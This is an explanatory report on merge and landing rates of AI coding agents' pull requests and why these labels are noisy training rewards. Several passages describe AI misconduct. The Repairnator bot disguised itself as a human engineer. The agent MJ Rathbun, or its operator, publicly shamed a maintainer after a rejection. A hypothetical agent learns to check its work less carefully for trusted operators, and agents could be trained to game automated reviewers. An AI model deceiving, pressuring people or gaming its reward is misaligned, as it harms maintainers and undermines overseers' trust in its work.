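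Submitters whose names were classified as Hispanic had 75% higher odds of having a pull request merged when the integrator's name was also classified as Hispanic than when it was classified as white. For Asian and Pacific Islander names, the corresponding increase was 36%. Favoritism could explain these differences, but so could other connections, since people with similar backgrounds may share an employer or a language, or already know each other. Nadri and colleagues adjusted for whether the two people lived in the same country, which only partly accounts for such connections.

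Their model and the one by Rastogi and colleagues both adjust for the submitter's past success rate, which creates a problem in the opposite direction. If reviewers have treated someone unfairly for years, that rate is already too low, and adjusting for it hides some of the unfairness. It's therefore hard to say whether the true effects are larger or smaller than the estimates. None of the three studies could isolate bias, because that would require comparing the same code under different names.

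### Anonymous review at Google

Hiding the author's name would be a direct way to remove such effects. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tried this at Google in early 2019 (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*), using a browser extension that removed the author's name from the company's review tool and related emails. They randomly assigned about three quarters of their volunteers to use the extension and the rest to review as usual. Those assigned to the extension reported on 5,217 reviews.

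In ordinary reviews, the reviewer correctly guessed the author 77% of the time. The part of the code being changed, or the nature of the change, often revealed who the author was, and some authors messaged the reviewer. Google also has "readability" reviews, in which a randomly assigned engineer checks that a change follows good practice in its programming language. In those reviews, the reviewer correctly guessed the author only 5% of the time.

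Anonymity seems to have had few drawbacks. Review times weren't significantly different from the control group's, although 36% of the reviewers felt anonymity had slowed them down. The company was no more likely to roll back changes they approved during the experiment than changes they approved just before or after it. Most reviewers said anonymity had no effect on fairness, and 31% said it made reviews fairer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not test whether it reduced bias.

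Reviewers rarely used the button that revealed the author's name. They sometimes used it to check whether the author was allowed to make the change or already knew about related work. So even when review is anonymous, a few decisions properly depend on who submitted the change.

Bias at a company may also be invisible in the merge label. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the amount of pushback authors got from reviewers at Google varied with all four traits. They estimate that this takes more than 1,000 extra engineer hours at the company every day. As with requests for style fixes, the label is still 1 if the change is eventually merged.

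### When the submitter is a machine

Software bots were submitting pull requests long before coding agents were. *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) examined 20.6 million pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020, a third of them from bots. Projects merged 72.53% of the pull requests from humans and 37.38% of those from bots. People took 13 minutes on average to respond to a human's pull request and 12.3 hours to respond to a bot's, even though the bots' changes were smaller.

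This is weak evidence of prejudice against bots. Most of the bots' pull requests updated the libraries a project depends on, while the human ones were much more varied. Some of these bots also close their own pull requests when a newer update makes them obsolete, which lowers the merge rate without anyone rejecting a change. Wyrich and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks and call for comparisons of similar contributions.

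Reviewers' neglect of bots may be a bigger problem than hostility toward them. In an earlier case study, *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), a refactoring bot sent 14 pull requests to a team of student developers. The team merged ten, left four open and rejected none. Few of the students felt responsible for reviewing the bot's work, and the bot couldn't ask them in person. Counting the four open pull requests as rejections would label them 0, even though nobody had objected to the code.

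The reviewers also changed what they looked for. They knew that the bot did not understand the purpose of the original code, so they mainly checked its changes for logical errors. This was a sensible response to knowing the author rather than prejudice.

The Repairnator project built a bot for fixing failed builds and hid from maintainers that it was a bot. In 2018, it proposed patches under the name Luc Esape, an invented software engineer, and maintainers merged five of them. The merges showed that a machine could write patches that people would accept as a colleague's work, but not how much the disguise helped. Measuring that would have required sending similar patches from an openly automated account.

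For today's agents, most evidence on disclosure is about attitudes. In the survey described earlier, developers were less willing to accept a routine cleanup if AI had written it, but the question was hypothetical, and people don't always act as they say they would.

### Separating the name from the code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports merge rates of 84% for agents' pull requests and 91% for humans'. Maintainers might distrust agents, agents might write worse code, or people might give agents different tasks. Any mixture of the three could produce this gap, so merge rates alone can't show how much the decision depends on who submitted the change.

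An experiment could separate them by varying the real author and the displayed author independently. Let *m*(code, name) be the merge rate for code by one author shown under the name of another. Then

*m*(human, human) − *m*(agent, agent) = [*m*(human, human) − *m*(human, agent)] + [*m*(human, agent) − *m*(agent, agent)].

The first bracket measures the effect of the name with the code held fixed, and the second measures the effect of the code with the name held fixed. Suppose maintainers merge 91% of human code and 84% of agent code, and would merge 88% of the human code if they thought an agent had written it. The name then accounts for three points of the gap and the code for four. People and agents would have to work on the same issues, or the second bracket would also include differences in the tasks.

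Reliably detecting a three-point effect would take about 1,600 reviews under each name, far more than METR's maintainers did. Sending falsely labeled patches to unsuspecting volunteers would abuse their time and trust, so maintainers would have to agree in advance to review code that might be submitted under a false name.

Even then, the effect of the submitter's name wouldn't all be prejudice. A maintainer might judge an agent's change more harshly because they expect nobody to be around to answer questions about the code, which is a reasonable concern if they're right.

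### Credit for the account

Agents often submit pull requests through a person's account, as Codex did in 2025. Maintainers then see that person's name instead of the agent's, so their merge decisions depend partly on the person's reputation.

Suppose the same agent submits patches through trusted accounts and new accounts, and 80% of its patches are correct in both cases. Maintainers check patches from trusted accounts less closely, and merge 98% of the correct ones and 70% of the faulty ones, compared with 85% and 20% from new accounts. These rates are invented, but they follow the mechanism that Tsay and colleagues suggest.

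| | Trusted account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches merged | 92% | 72% |
| Share of merged patches that are correct | 85% | 94% |
| Increase in the chance of a merge if a faulty patch is corrected | 28 points | 65 points |

The agent gets 20 points more credit under the trusted account for work of the same quality. If a trainer compared two equally good agents, the one with more trusted users would look better.

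The extra credit can also go to unrelated habits. Suppose trusted operators usually tell the agent to skip tests, so 80% of its patches for them lack tests, compared with 20% of its patches for newcomers. If each group supplies half of the data, projects merge 88% of the patches without tests and 76% of those with them. Training on these labels would teach the agent to leave out tests, even though tests don't affect merge decisions in this example.

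A trainer can correct for this by subtracting each account's average merge rate from its labels, provided there are enough decisions per account to estimate it. The subtraction doesn't change the difference in the last row of the table: correcting a faulty patch still gains the agent less than half as much under a trusted account. If the agent can tell from the project's history whose account it is using, it could learn to check its work less carefully for the operators whom maintainers trust most.

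## Why are pull requests closed for reasons other than the code?

Some pull requests are labeled 0 for reasons that have little to do with the code or the submitter's reputation. A colleague may have already fixed the bug, the operator may only have been trying out an agent, or a bot may have closed the pull request after a week without activity. Gousios and colleagues found in 2014 that faulty code explained only a minority of rejections. Four newer studies examine why projects reject agents' work.

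### What 353 rejections looked like

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. The team removed 1,249 that had no human comments and called the remaining 9,799 "human-reviewed". They then read a sample of 717, of which 353 were rejected and 364 merged. Two people judged each one independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

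A rejection counted as an agent failure if checks or tests had failed, or if a reviewer said the change didn't work. Workflow reasons for rejection included duplicates, superseded changes, inactivity, test submissions and pull requests sent to the wrong place.

| Rejected pull requests | Agent failure | Workflow reason | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents (353) | 35.7% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
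| Devin (153) | 24.2% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| Codex (113) | 47.8% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Copilot (57) | 33.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% |

Not every pull request in this "human-reviewed" sample had a human comment, since the unexplained third had no visible comments or CI failures. The filter probably removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed, but kept those that nobody had reviewed.

Of the merged pull requests, 79.1% had no feedback loop, 15.4% needed visible help from a reviewer through feedback or commits, and 5.5% were too ambiguous to classify. Merges also differed between agents, with reviewers helping on 25 of Devin's 107 but only one of Codex's 167. This doesn't show that Codex needed less help, because its users could fix problems before opening a pull request.

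### If "closed" meant "bad code"

Suppose a trainer assumes that maintainers closed every rejected pull request because its code was bad. Let *u* be the share of unexplained closures for which that is true. The trainer is then right in

35.7% + 33.1% × *u*

of cases. That comes to 35.7% if none of the unexplained closures were about the code, and 68.8% if all of them were. If they resemble the explained closures, 126 of which were agent failures and 110 of which were not, the trainer is right about 53% of the time. The range is 24% to 55% for Devin and 48% to 83% for Codex.

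This calculation assumes that the sample represents closed pull requests in general and that the readers identified the real reasons for closing them. The second assumption is less certain, because a check can fail when the testing system is broken, and a maintainer can close a pull request with failing tests for an unrelated reason.

The range is also based on why pull requests were closed, so it may exclude some that had bad code but were closed for another reason, such as being duplicates. If a quarter of the workflow closures also contained bad code, the lower limit would rise from 35.7% to about 43%.

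Workflow closures can distort comparisons between agents. In the set of 9,799, projects merged 71.0% of Codex's pull requests and 53.6% of Devin's. Without the estimated workflow closures, the rates are 75% and 68%. Without the unexplained closures as well, they are 84% and 83%, so nearly the whole gap disappears. These are rough estimates from fewer than 160 rejections per agent, but they suggest that Devin's low merge rate reflects how people used it as much as the code it wrote.

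### Why the studies disagree

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* compares pull requests generated with Claude Code to human-written ones that the same developers submitted to the same projects. The agent pull requests were merged 83.8% of the time, and the human ones 91.0%. Because the developers were the same, differences in reputation can't explain much of the gap.

The team read all 92 rejected agent pull requests. In 12.0% of them, the project had chosen another solution, and 5.4% existed only to trigger automatic checks. Another 3.3% were too large to review, and 3.3% were obsolete. Only 4.4% had a technical problem such as poor design or a new bug. But 64.1% had no explanation, and the team didn't classify the 51 rejections in the comparison set. It's therefore impossible to say whether worse code or more throwaway submissions caused the gap.

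Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied only bug fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, reasoning that projects are more likely to reject these on technical grounds. They sampled 306 of 1,497 rejected fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude and sorted the reasons for rejection into 14 categories. They left out Codex because they couldn't reliably identify its contribution.

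*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. The last column below combines each study's categories for faulty code, poor design and failed checks.

| Study | Rejections read | Project size | No visible reason | Problem with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 353, five agents | 500 stars or more | 33.1% | 35.7% |
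| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 92, Claude Code | 10 or more | 64.1% | 4.4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes, four agents | 100 or more | 49.3% | 14% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545, five agents | 100 or more | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, humans | 109 | 100 or more | 62.4% | 6.4% |

The mix of agents explains little of the difference between the two studies' shares of unexplained closures. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found no visible reason for 35.4% of Codex rejections and 36.8% of Copilot rejections, while Nakashima and colleagues found none for 82.6% and 80.7%. The first study excluded pull requests without human comments, but that doesn't explain the difference either. The exclusion removed 654 rejections, and even if all of them were unexplained, including them would raise the study's overall share only from 33% to 43%.

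The most likely explanation is that the readers treated unexplained closures differently. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the review discussion, while the team behind the 353 rejections also accepted indirect evidence such as a failed check. If a maintainer closes a pull request without comment while its tests are failing, that team would count an agent failure, and Nakashima and colleagues would probably record no reason. Counting it as a failure is a sensible guess about why the maintainer closed it.

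The category names can also be misleading. Abujadallah and colleagues list "wrong approach" as an implementation problem, but define it as a pull request that became unnecessary because someone solved the issue another way. Other studies would call that superseded. In their 26 "provider" cases, the agent's service crashed or hit a usage limit, and some of these pull requests contained no commits.

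Some of the disagreement is human error. Inter-rater agreement (kappa) was only 0.49 in the Claude Code study, and a third reader had to settle 93 of the 306 cases in Abujadallah and colleagues' study.

Maintainers also give no explanation for a large share of the human pull requests they reject, so silence isn't good evidence that they dismissed an agent's code because a machine wrote it.

### Superseded work and experiments

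A pull request is superseded when another change makes it unnecessary. At Mattermost, a messaging platform, the team closed one of Claude Code's pull requests because they had decided to solve the underlying problem differently for now, according to *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. A pull request is a duplicate when an earlier one already addresses the same problem. Agents make duplicates more likely because several people can assign an agent to the same open issue on the same day without reading the discussion.

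Sometimes a project uses code from a pull request it closed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes maintainers who moved the useful part of a submission into a new pull request and closed the original. The original gets a label of 0 even though part of its code was merged.

Some pull requests were never meant to be merged. Nakashima and colleagues quote a developer who opened one as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this" and then closed it. Developers also open pull requests only to run CI, and close them once they have the results. In both cases the agent may have done exactly what its operator wanted, but the label is 0 because the pull request wasn't merged.

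### Abandonment and stale bots

A stale bot is a program that closes pull requests after a set period without activity. It closes them whether the contributor or the maintainer stopped responding, although the closure means something very different in each case.

Some pull requests are closed because the submitter stops responding. In a pull request to ApeWorX's Ape project, a reviewer linked to an unresolved comment on the code and said they were waiting for a fix. The contributor never made one, and a bot eventually closed the pull request. The label of 0 is fairly reasonable here, since a problem raised in review was still there at the end.

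A pull request can also be closed because the agent that submitted it has stopped working. Abujadallah and colleagues quote a developer who closed one because Devin was unreachable and its session might have died. That closure reflects a product failure, which a trainer might want to know about, rather than a judgment on the patch.

In other cases the reviewer stops responding. Devin can close its own pull requests automatically, and in one of Nakashima and colleagues' examples it did so after seven days without activity. An agent could answer every comment within minutes and still receive a label of 0 because its reviewer was busy for eight days. Neither study separates these cases from those in which the submitter stopped responding.

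In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejected pull requests and at most 3.7% of any other agent's. Devin's merge rate was 55.5%, but it would be about 65% if the inactive pull requests were excluded, so a setting in the product may have lowered the rate by about nine points.

Nakashima and colleagues also tested simple rules for finding closures that nobody explained. One rule flags a pull request if its author closed it within seven days. Another flags it if it was closed within 45 days by someone who had left no comment. The rules' average precision was 69% and 73%, so filtering with them would also discard a fair number of rejections with a stated reason.

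### Reviewers who can't keep up

Rejecting a pull request can take as much work as merging one. In Abujadallah and colleagues' data, rejected fixes had a median of 1 to 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with two for merged fixes. Fixes rejected because they were no longer relevant had a median of three.

The number of submissions has meanwhile grown. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey suggesting that about a quarter of incoming pull requests may be "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that large projects were affected most and that their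 maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a growing backlog of pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a query engine that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. CI jobs sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

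Lamb used to think that anyone who had learned the project well enough to open a pull request deserved a review. The effort of writing the code showed that the author cared about the project, and a review reciprocated that effort. A short prompt to an agent shows much less commitment, but reviewing the code takes as long as before.

The project now limits contributors without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) to three open pull requests. Its maintainers also identify prolific authors who seem to put in little effort, and close their pull requests when they leave comments unanswered or reply with plainly unedited agent output. Some of those pull requests may contain good code, but the maintainers have decided that finding out isn't worth their time, and the merge label records that decision as a 0.

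It can be reasonable to close a pull request for reasons other than its code. Lamb says that a lot of AI-generated code is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has, and admits that human-written code often does too. A series of pull requests to DataFusion added special cases for particular queries, and each one introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. A patch in such a series could work on the query it was written for and still be bad for the project.

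Careful review can also improve code a great deal when the reviewer has time. One change to DataFusion shrank from over 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. Reviewing pull requests that their own authors haven't read leaves less time for this kind of work.

In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains that new contributors once received priority because the project needed programmers and helping people learn built the community. Lamb now doubts that anyone is learning much when review comments get AI-generated replies within minutes, and plans to give priority to people who actually use the software.

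Some contributors may care more about the merge than the project. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that people use AI to collect contributions that will impress employers. Neil gives no data on how common this is and acknowledges that some contributors are genuinely interested.

### Limits and bans

GitHub introduced pull request limits in June 2026. A project can cap how many pull requests each user without write access has open at once, and it can exempt contributors it trusts. Drafts don't count, but pull requests that an agent opens count toward its user's limit. In August, GitHub extended the feature to whole organizations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

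These limits should make reviewers' work easier, and a maintainer of AutoGPT told GitHub that the limits had made people want to review again. They could also create a new kind of uninformative closure. A contributor who has reached the limit can't open another pull request until one is merged or closed. Contributors can't merge their own work, so they might close a good change to make room for one they care about more.

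GitHub also lets projects accept pull requests only from collaborators, the people a project has added as members. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that restrictions like this reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious releases came from accounts that were already trusted.

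Some projects refuse AI-written contributions altogether. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such policies, listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026. They include the photo manager immich, the browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox OS. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI-generated content only in contributions from outsiders. The C library stb also rejects code that an AI tool has reviewed. The catalogue relies partly on suggestions from readers, so it probably misses some projects.

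Bans on AI-written code are hard to enforce because maintainers often have to guess whether AI wrote it. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or retitled as slop, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Only about 14% of the submitters had initially disclosed using AI. Under a ban, the same patch could therefore get a reward label of 0 if its submitter discloses using AI and 1 if not.

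Projects closed 97.9% of these pull requests unmerged, half of them within about six hours. Raskin and colleagues chose pull requests that maintainers had already condemned, so these figures don't show how projects treat agents' work in general. Their breakdown of the maintainers' reasons is more useful. A pull request could have more than one reason. These are the most common, with two direct complaints about whether the code works included for comparison.

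| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| No value to the project | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicate | 76 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 |
| Failed build | 42 |

Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 339 of the 439 pull requests closed with no reason given. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers may stop explaining their decisions after many similar submissions, though a policy of not replying would produce the same pattern.

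Closing a pull request because of its author's profile is the hardest of these to defend. In Transformers, a bot flags accounts that are new or have copied an unusual number of repositories in a day. The check probably catches a lot of spam, but it can also flag a keen beginner with a correct patch.

The survey of 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggests that most reviewers don't reject a change just because AI wrote it. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that made sense for the project, testing beyond CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. If those things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. An agent could write a flawless patch that meets only the first of these conditions.

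### The matplotlib episode

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. It addressed an issue that the project had marked as good for beginners (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the issue was meant for human contributors.

A blog post then appeared in the agent's name, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In a comment on the pull request, the agent's account linked to the post and told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder." It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) points out that the agent's operator could have written the post or prompted an AI tool to write it. The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously.

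An experienced maintainer could have made the change quickly, but the project had left the issue open so that a newcomer could learn how to contribute. A perfect patch from an agent would have made the library slightly faster but taken away that opportunity. Judging only the code ignores this purpose. Shambaugh replied to the demand to do so by saying that speed was one consideration among several, including the burden on reviewers, trust and the health of the community, and that the policy might change as AI becomes more reliable.

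According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post in the agent's name, the first version of the code mechanically replaced all 52 uses of one function, and CI failed almost immediately because the replacement handled some arrays differently. If Shambaugh had closed the pull request without giving a reason, a researcher could easily have assumed the failed build was why.

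## What do landing rates at Meta and Google measure?

Public GitHub data don't show the tasks an agent tried and failed, or the patches its operator discarded privately. Companies can log both for their own agents. Meta calls a proposed change a diff and calls merging it landing, so its engineers report landing rates instead of merge rates. Published rates range from 9% to 100%, but they often measure different things.

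A task has to get through several stages before it ends in a landed diff:

landed/tasks = (attempted/tasks) × (published/attempted) × (reviewed/published) × (approved/reviewed) × (landed/approved)

The company chooses which tasks the agent attempts. Automatic checks determine which patches are published for review, and then someone has to review, approve and land them. A landing rate can use the count at any earlier stage as its denominator. If 80% get through each of the five steps from attempted task to landed diff, the landing rate is 33% when measured from attempted tasks, 51% from published diffs and 80% from approved diffs. Only the share of reviewed diffs that are approved directly reflects what reviewers thought of the changes.

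### Meta's Engineering Agent

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which repairs failing tests. When a test fails in code that has already landed, a rule-based bot looks for the change that broke it and files a task. The agent then searches the code, edits it and runs tests. The system publishes a diff for the team that owns the test only if the patch makes the failing test pass, a language model judges that engineers would accept it, and it passes CI.

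Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 diffs. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405.

- reviewed/published = 1,285/1,589 = 81%
- landed/reviewed = 405/1,285 = 31.5%
- landed/published = 405/1,589 = 25.5%

A single comment counts as a review, even if it doesn't assess the code. In one example, all an engineer did was say they had no context on the change and ask a colleague to find someone suitable. The 31.5% is therefore not quite an approval rate.

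The other 304 diffs got no review. If they had landed as often as the reviewed diffs, the overall rate would have been 31.5% instead of 25.5%. But engineers may have ignored the diffs that looked least promising, in which case reviewing them would have raised the rate by less.

Neither landing rate includes attempts that never became diffs. In an offline test on 123 past failures, the agent fixed 42.3%. In a separate test, the judge rejected 83 of 244 patches, or 34%. If production work resembled both tests, a 25.5% landing rate would mean that about 7% of attempts ended in a landed diff (0.423 × 0.66 × 0.255). This estimate is very rough because it leaves out CI failures and because an engineer had already solved each of the 123 cases by changing the source code.

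The judge was also a weak filter. Engineers considered 57 of the 244 patches (23%) acceptable. The judge passed 161 patches, of which 46 (29%) were acceptable. It rejected only 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches, so reviewers still had to turn down many of the rest.

Many diffs failed to land because of timing. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 of the engineers' comments by theme, and 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. The comments weren't a random sample, so the share of all refusals with this cause could differ from 47%. Meta responded by checking that a test still fails before the agent starts, and by withholding the agent's diff if the task already has one attached. These changes should raise the landing rate even if the agent's patches don't improve. Meta also gave engineers incentives to review more AI-written code, which could raise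 the rate by increasing the share of diffs reviewed.

Another 19 comments discussed partly correct fixes. Engineers sometimes landed such a fix because it improved on the current code, and sometimes used it to locate the problem before writing their own. The agent may have been equally helpful in both cases, but only landing its fix produces a label of 1.

### Eleven kinds of warning at WhatsApp

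Landing rates also vary a lot between tasks within one system. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coding system at Meta's WhatsApp. In 2024, the team used it to fix 11 kinds of warning from linters, programs that search code for suspicious patterns. Mao and colleagues call a diff "closed" when it enters the main code, the opposite of what a closed pull request usually means on GitHub. These are seven of the 11 close rates.

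| Warning | What the fix addresses | Diffs landed without edits | Close rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftLint | Slow Swift code | 15 | 100% |
| Infer | Memory leaks and similar faults in Objective-C | 90 | 87% |
| PowerShell | Calls to an unsafe Erlang library | 252 | 83% |
| Convert | Data conversions in Erlang | 105 | 41% |
| Intents | Android calls that should go through an internal wrapper | 708 | 31% |
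| ClangTidy | Mostly inconsistent annotations in C-family languages | 65 | 18% |
| Broadcast | A similar Android problem to Intents | 4 | 9% |

The highest and lowest landing rates are based on very few diffs. The highest comes from 15 diffs that all landed, a result statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. The lowest, 9%, comes from four landed diffs out of roughly 44.

The PowerShell rate depends heavily on the denominator. The system generated 632 of these diffs. Reviewers accepted 252 unchanged, and engineers took over another 312 and edited them before landing. The team abandoned the other 68, of which 16 were duplicates and 52 could not be salvaged. The published close rate is 252/(252 + 52) = 83%, which leaves out the duplicates and every diff that an engineer edited. Of all 632 diffs, 40% landed unchanged and 89% landed in some form. Most of the edits were minor, such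 as fixing names or formatting, so 40% probably understates how often the agent's approach was right.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gap between PowerShell and Intents to reviewer assignment. PowerShell and Infer fixes went to a dedicated team, while Intents fixes went to code owners across the organization, who ignored many of them. The system eventually abandoned ignored diffs and created them again. If an owner ignores a fix twice and lands the third copy, the close rate for that fix is 33%, even though nobody objected to it. A trainer would get two labels of 0 and one label of 1 for essentially the same code.

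The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewers, because the warnings also differ in language and difficulty. Intents fixes required the model to infer information about each call, which may have caused more errors. The dedicated team's project also had a stated goal of removing every PowerShell warning, so its reviewers had a reason to complete the work.

Mao and colleagues report that engineers accepted about 60% of WhatsCode's changes with one click and took over and revised the other 40%. They call this split consistent across tasks, but their detailed counts don't fit it well. Engineers left 45% of the landed PowerShell diffs unedited, and 37% (108 of 290) of those in an earlier project that matched privacy requirements to automatic checks.

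A one-click acceptance may not mean much either. Some reviewers treated AI-written diffs as routine edits that didn't change behavior, even when the description said otherwise, and approved them without taking responsibility for the result.

### Routing diffs to reviewers

RACER, another Meta agent, also chooses its own tasks. It scans the company's code for problems such as unused or overly complicated functions, creates tasks, writes patches and finds someone to review them (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*).

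Finding a reviewer is harder when no person wrote the change, so Meta had to adapt its usual system for recommending reviewers. Mockus and colleagues say that poor recommendations can reduce engagement and landing rates, but they don't measure the size of the effect. The WhatsCode comparison and the comments on the Engineering Agent make the claim plausible.

Even a well-chosen reviewer may have too many diffs to read. RACER's output created what its developers call a "wall of diffs", much like the backlogs in open-source projects. In response, they took each reviewer's queue into account, gave people credit for reviews and formed dedicated review groups. Two identical patches could therefore get different labels depending on their assigned reviewers' expertise and workload.

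Of the landed diffs that RACER initiated, 35% contained no human changes. This isn't a landing rate, because the denominator excludes diffs that didn't land. If 100 diffs land and 35 are unedited, the figure is 35% whether RACER published 100 diffs or 1,000.

The landed diffs needed different amounts of human help. Meta uses engineers' activity in its development tools to estimate how much time they spend on each diff. An unedited RACER diff took 4% as much time as an ordinary human-written one, and an edited RACER diff took 34%. The merge label is 1 in both cases, although the edited diff took about eight times as much engineer time.

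### When a model approves the diff

Meta's RADAR system can land low-risk diffs without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that diffs per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

RADAR treats changes differently depending on where they come from. A RACER diff goes through these steps:

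1. RADAR checks the record of the runbook, the set of instructions that RACER uses for one type of change. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts or human rejections. It must also have landed a minimum number of diffs and not exceeded its daily limit.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to open-source code.
3. The Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely the change is to cause harm, must fall below a threshold.
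4. A language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the diff to a human reviewer.
5. The diff lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR lets automated edits skip the risk score and the language model if they follow an exact rule that someone approved in advance. For human-written diffs, it is stricter about risk and by default considers only the safest 5%.

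Meta built the Diff Risk Score by fine-tuning one of its Llama models to predict whether a change will cause a production incident. It used the score to let low-risk changes land during periods when teams normally freeze their code, including more than 10,000 during one event in 2024. In RADAR, the default threshold for AI-written diffs admits the safest 20%, while runbooks with strong records can use one that admits the safest 50%. A low score doesn't mean that a change is useful, since a patch that adds a pointless comment is very unlikely to cause an incident.

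RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues also report an approval rate of 60.31%, which appears to cover only the most recent week. RADAR-reviewed diffs had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These low rates partly reflect which diffs RADAR admits. Suppose half of a company's diffs are low-risk and half are high-risk, and engineers later revert 1% of the low-risk diffs and 3% of the high-risk ones, whoever reviews the code. If RADAR handles only the low-risk half, its revert rate will be a third of the rate for the rest, even though it hasn't prevented any reverts.

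The risk score could produce an even larger difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing diffs would be among the unflagged 90%, so unflagged diffs would cause incidents at about a thirteenth the rate of flagged ones. RADAR's thresholds are usually much stricter, and it excludes runbooks with recent incidents.

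Adams and colleagues seem to calculate these rates over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land. Nobody can revert a diff that never landed, so including such diffs would also lower the revert rate.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal, but it is still decent evidence that RADAR can land many routine changes without causing frequent incidents. To find out whether human review would have caught more problems, Meta could randomly assign some eligible diffs to human reviewers and let RADAR handle the others.

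A landing under RADAR mainly means that the change came from a source with a good record and that two models rated it safe. Using these landings as rewards would train the agent to write changes that those models rate as safe, which raises the same problems as using a merge-predicting model as the reward. If both models miss a type of bug, the agent gets the full reward for it unless the trainer changes the label after a revert. Identical code can also get different labels depending on its source, because RADAR can land a change from one runbook and block the same change from another that has a history of reverts.

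### Landed changes and plausible patches at Google

Google's reports on code migrations count changes that entered the company's code. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to convert 39 kinds of ID from 32 to 64 bits before the 32-bit numbers ran out. A language model edited the files, and the system discarded edits that didn't compile or broke tests. A developer checked the remaining edits and sent them to the code's owners for approval.

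Over 12 months, the project landed 595 changes. The model wrote 214 of them alone, developers revised another 229 that the model had started, and developers wrote the remaining 152 themselves. Ziftci and colleagues count the first two groups together when they report that the model generated 74.45% of the changes.

That figure is a share of the completed work, so it doesn't measure how often the model succeeded. When the model failed on a file, a developer made the edit by hand, and the result counted as a human-written change. The failed attempt doesn't appear in the figures. Some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the model's code, such as a test that was already broken. Of the 443 landed changes that the model started, 48% needed no human edits.

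Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, give a figure of 80% for the same kind of migration, but this is the share of modified code that AI wrote. They also found that engineers usually had to undo some wrong or unnecessary edits by the model. AI can therefore write a high share of the code in landed changes and still make frequent mistakes. The researchers prefer to measure the time saved on the whole migration, since even a flawed draft can show an engineer where the code needs to change.

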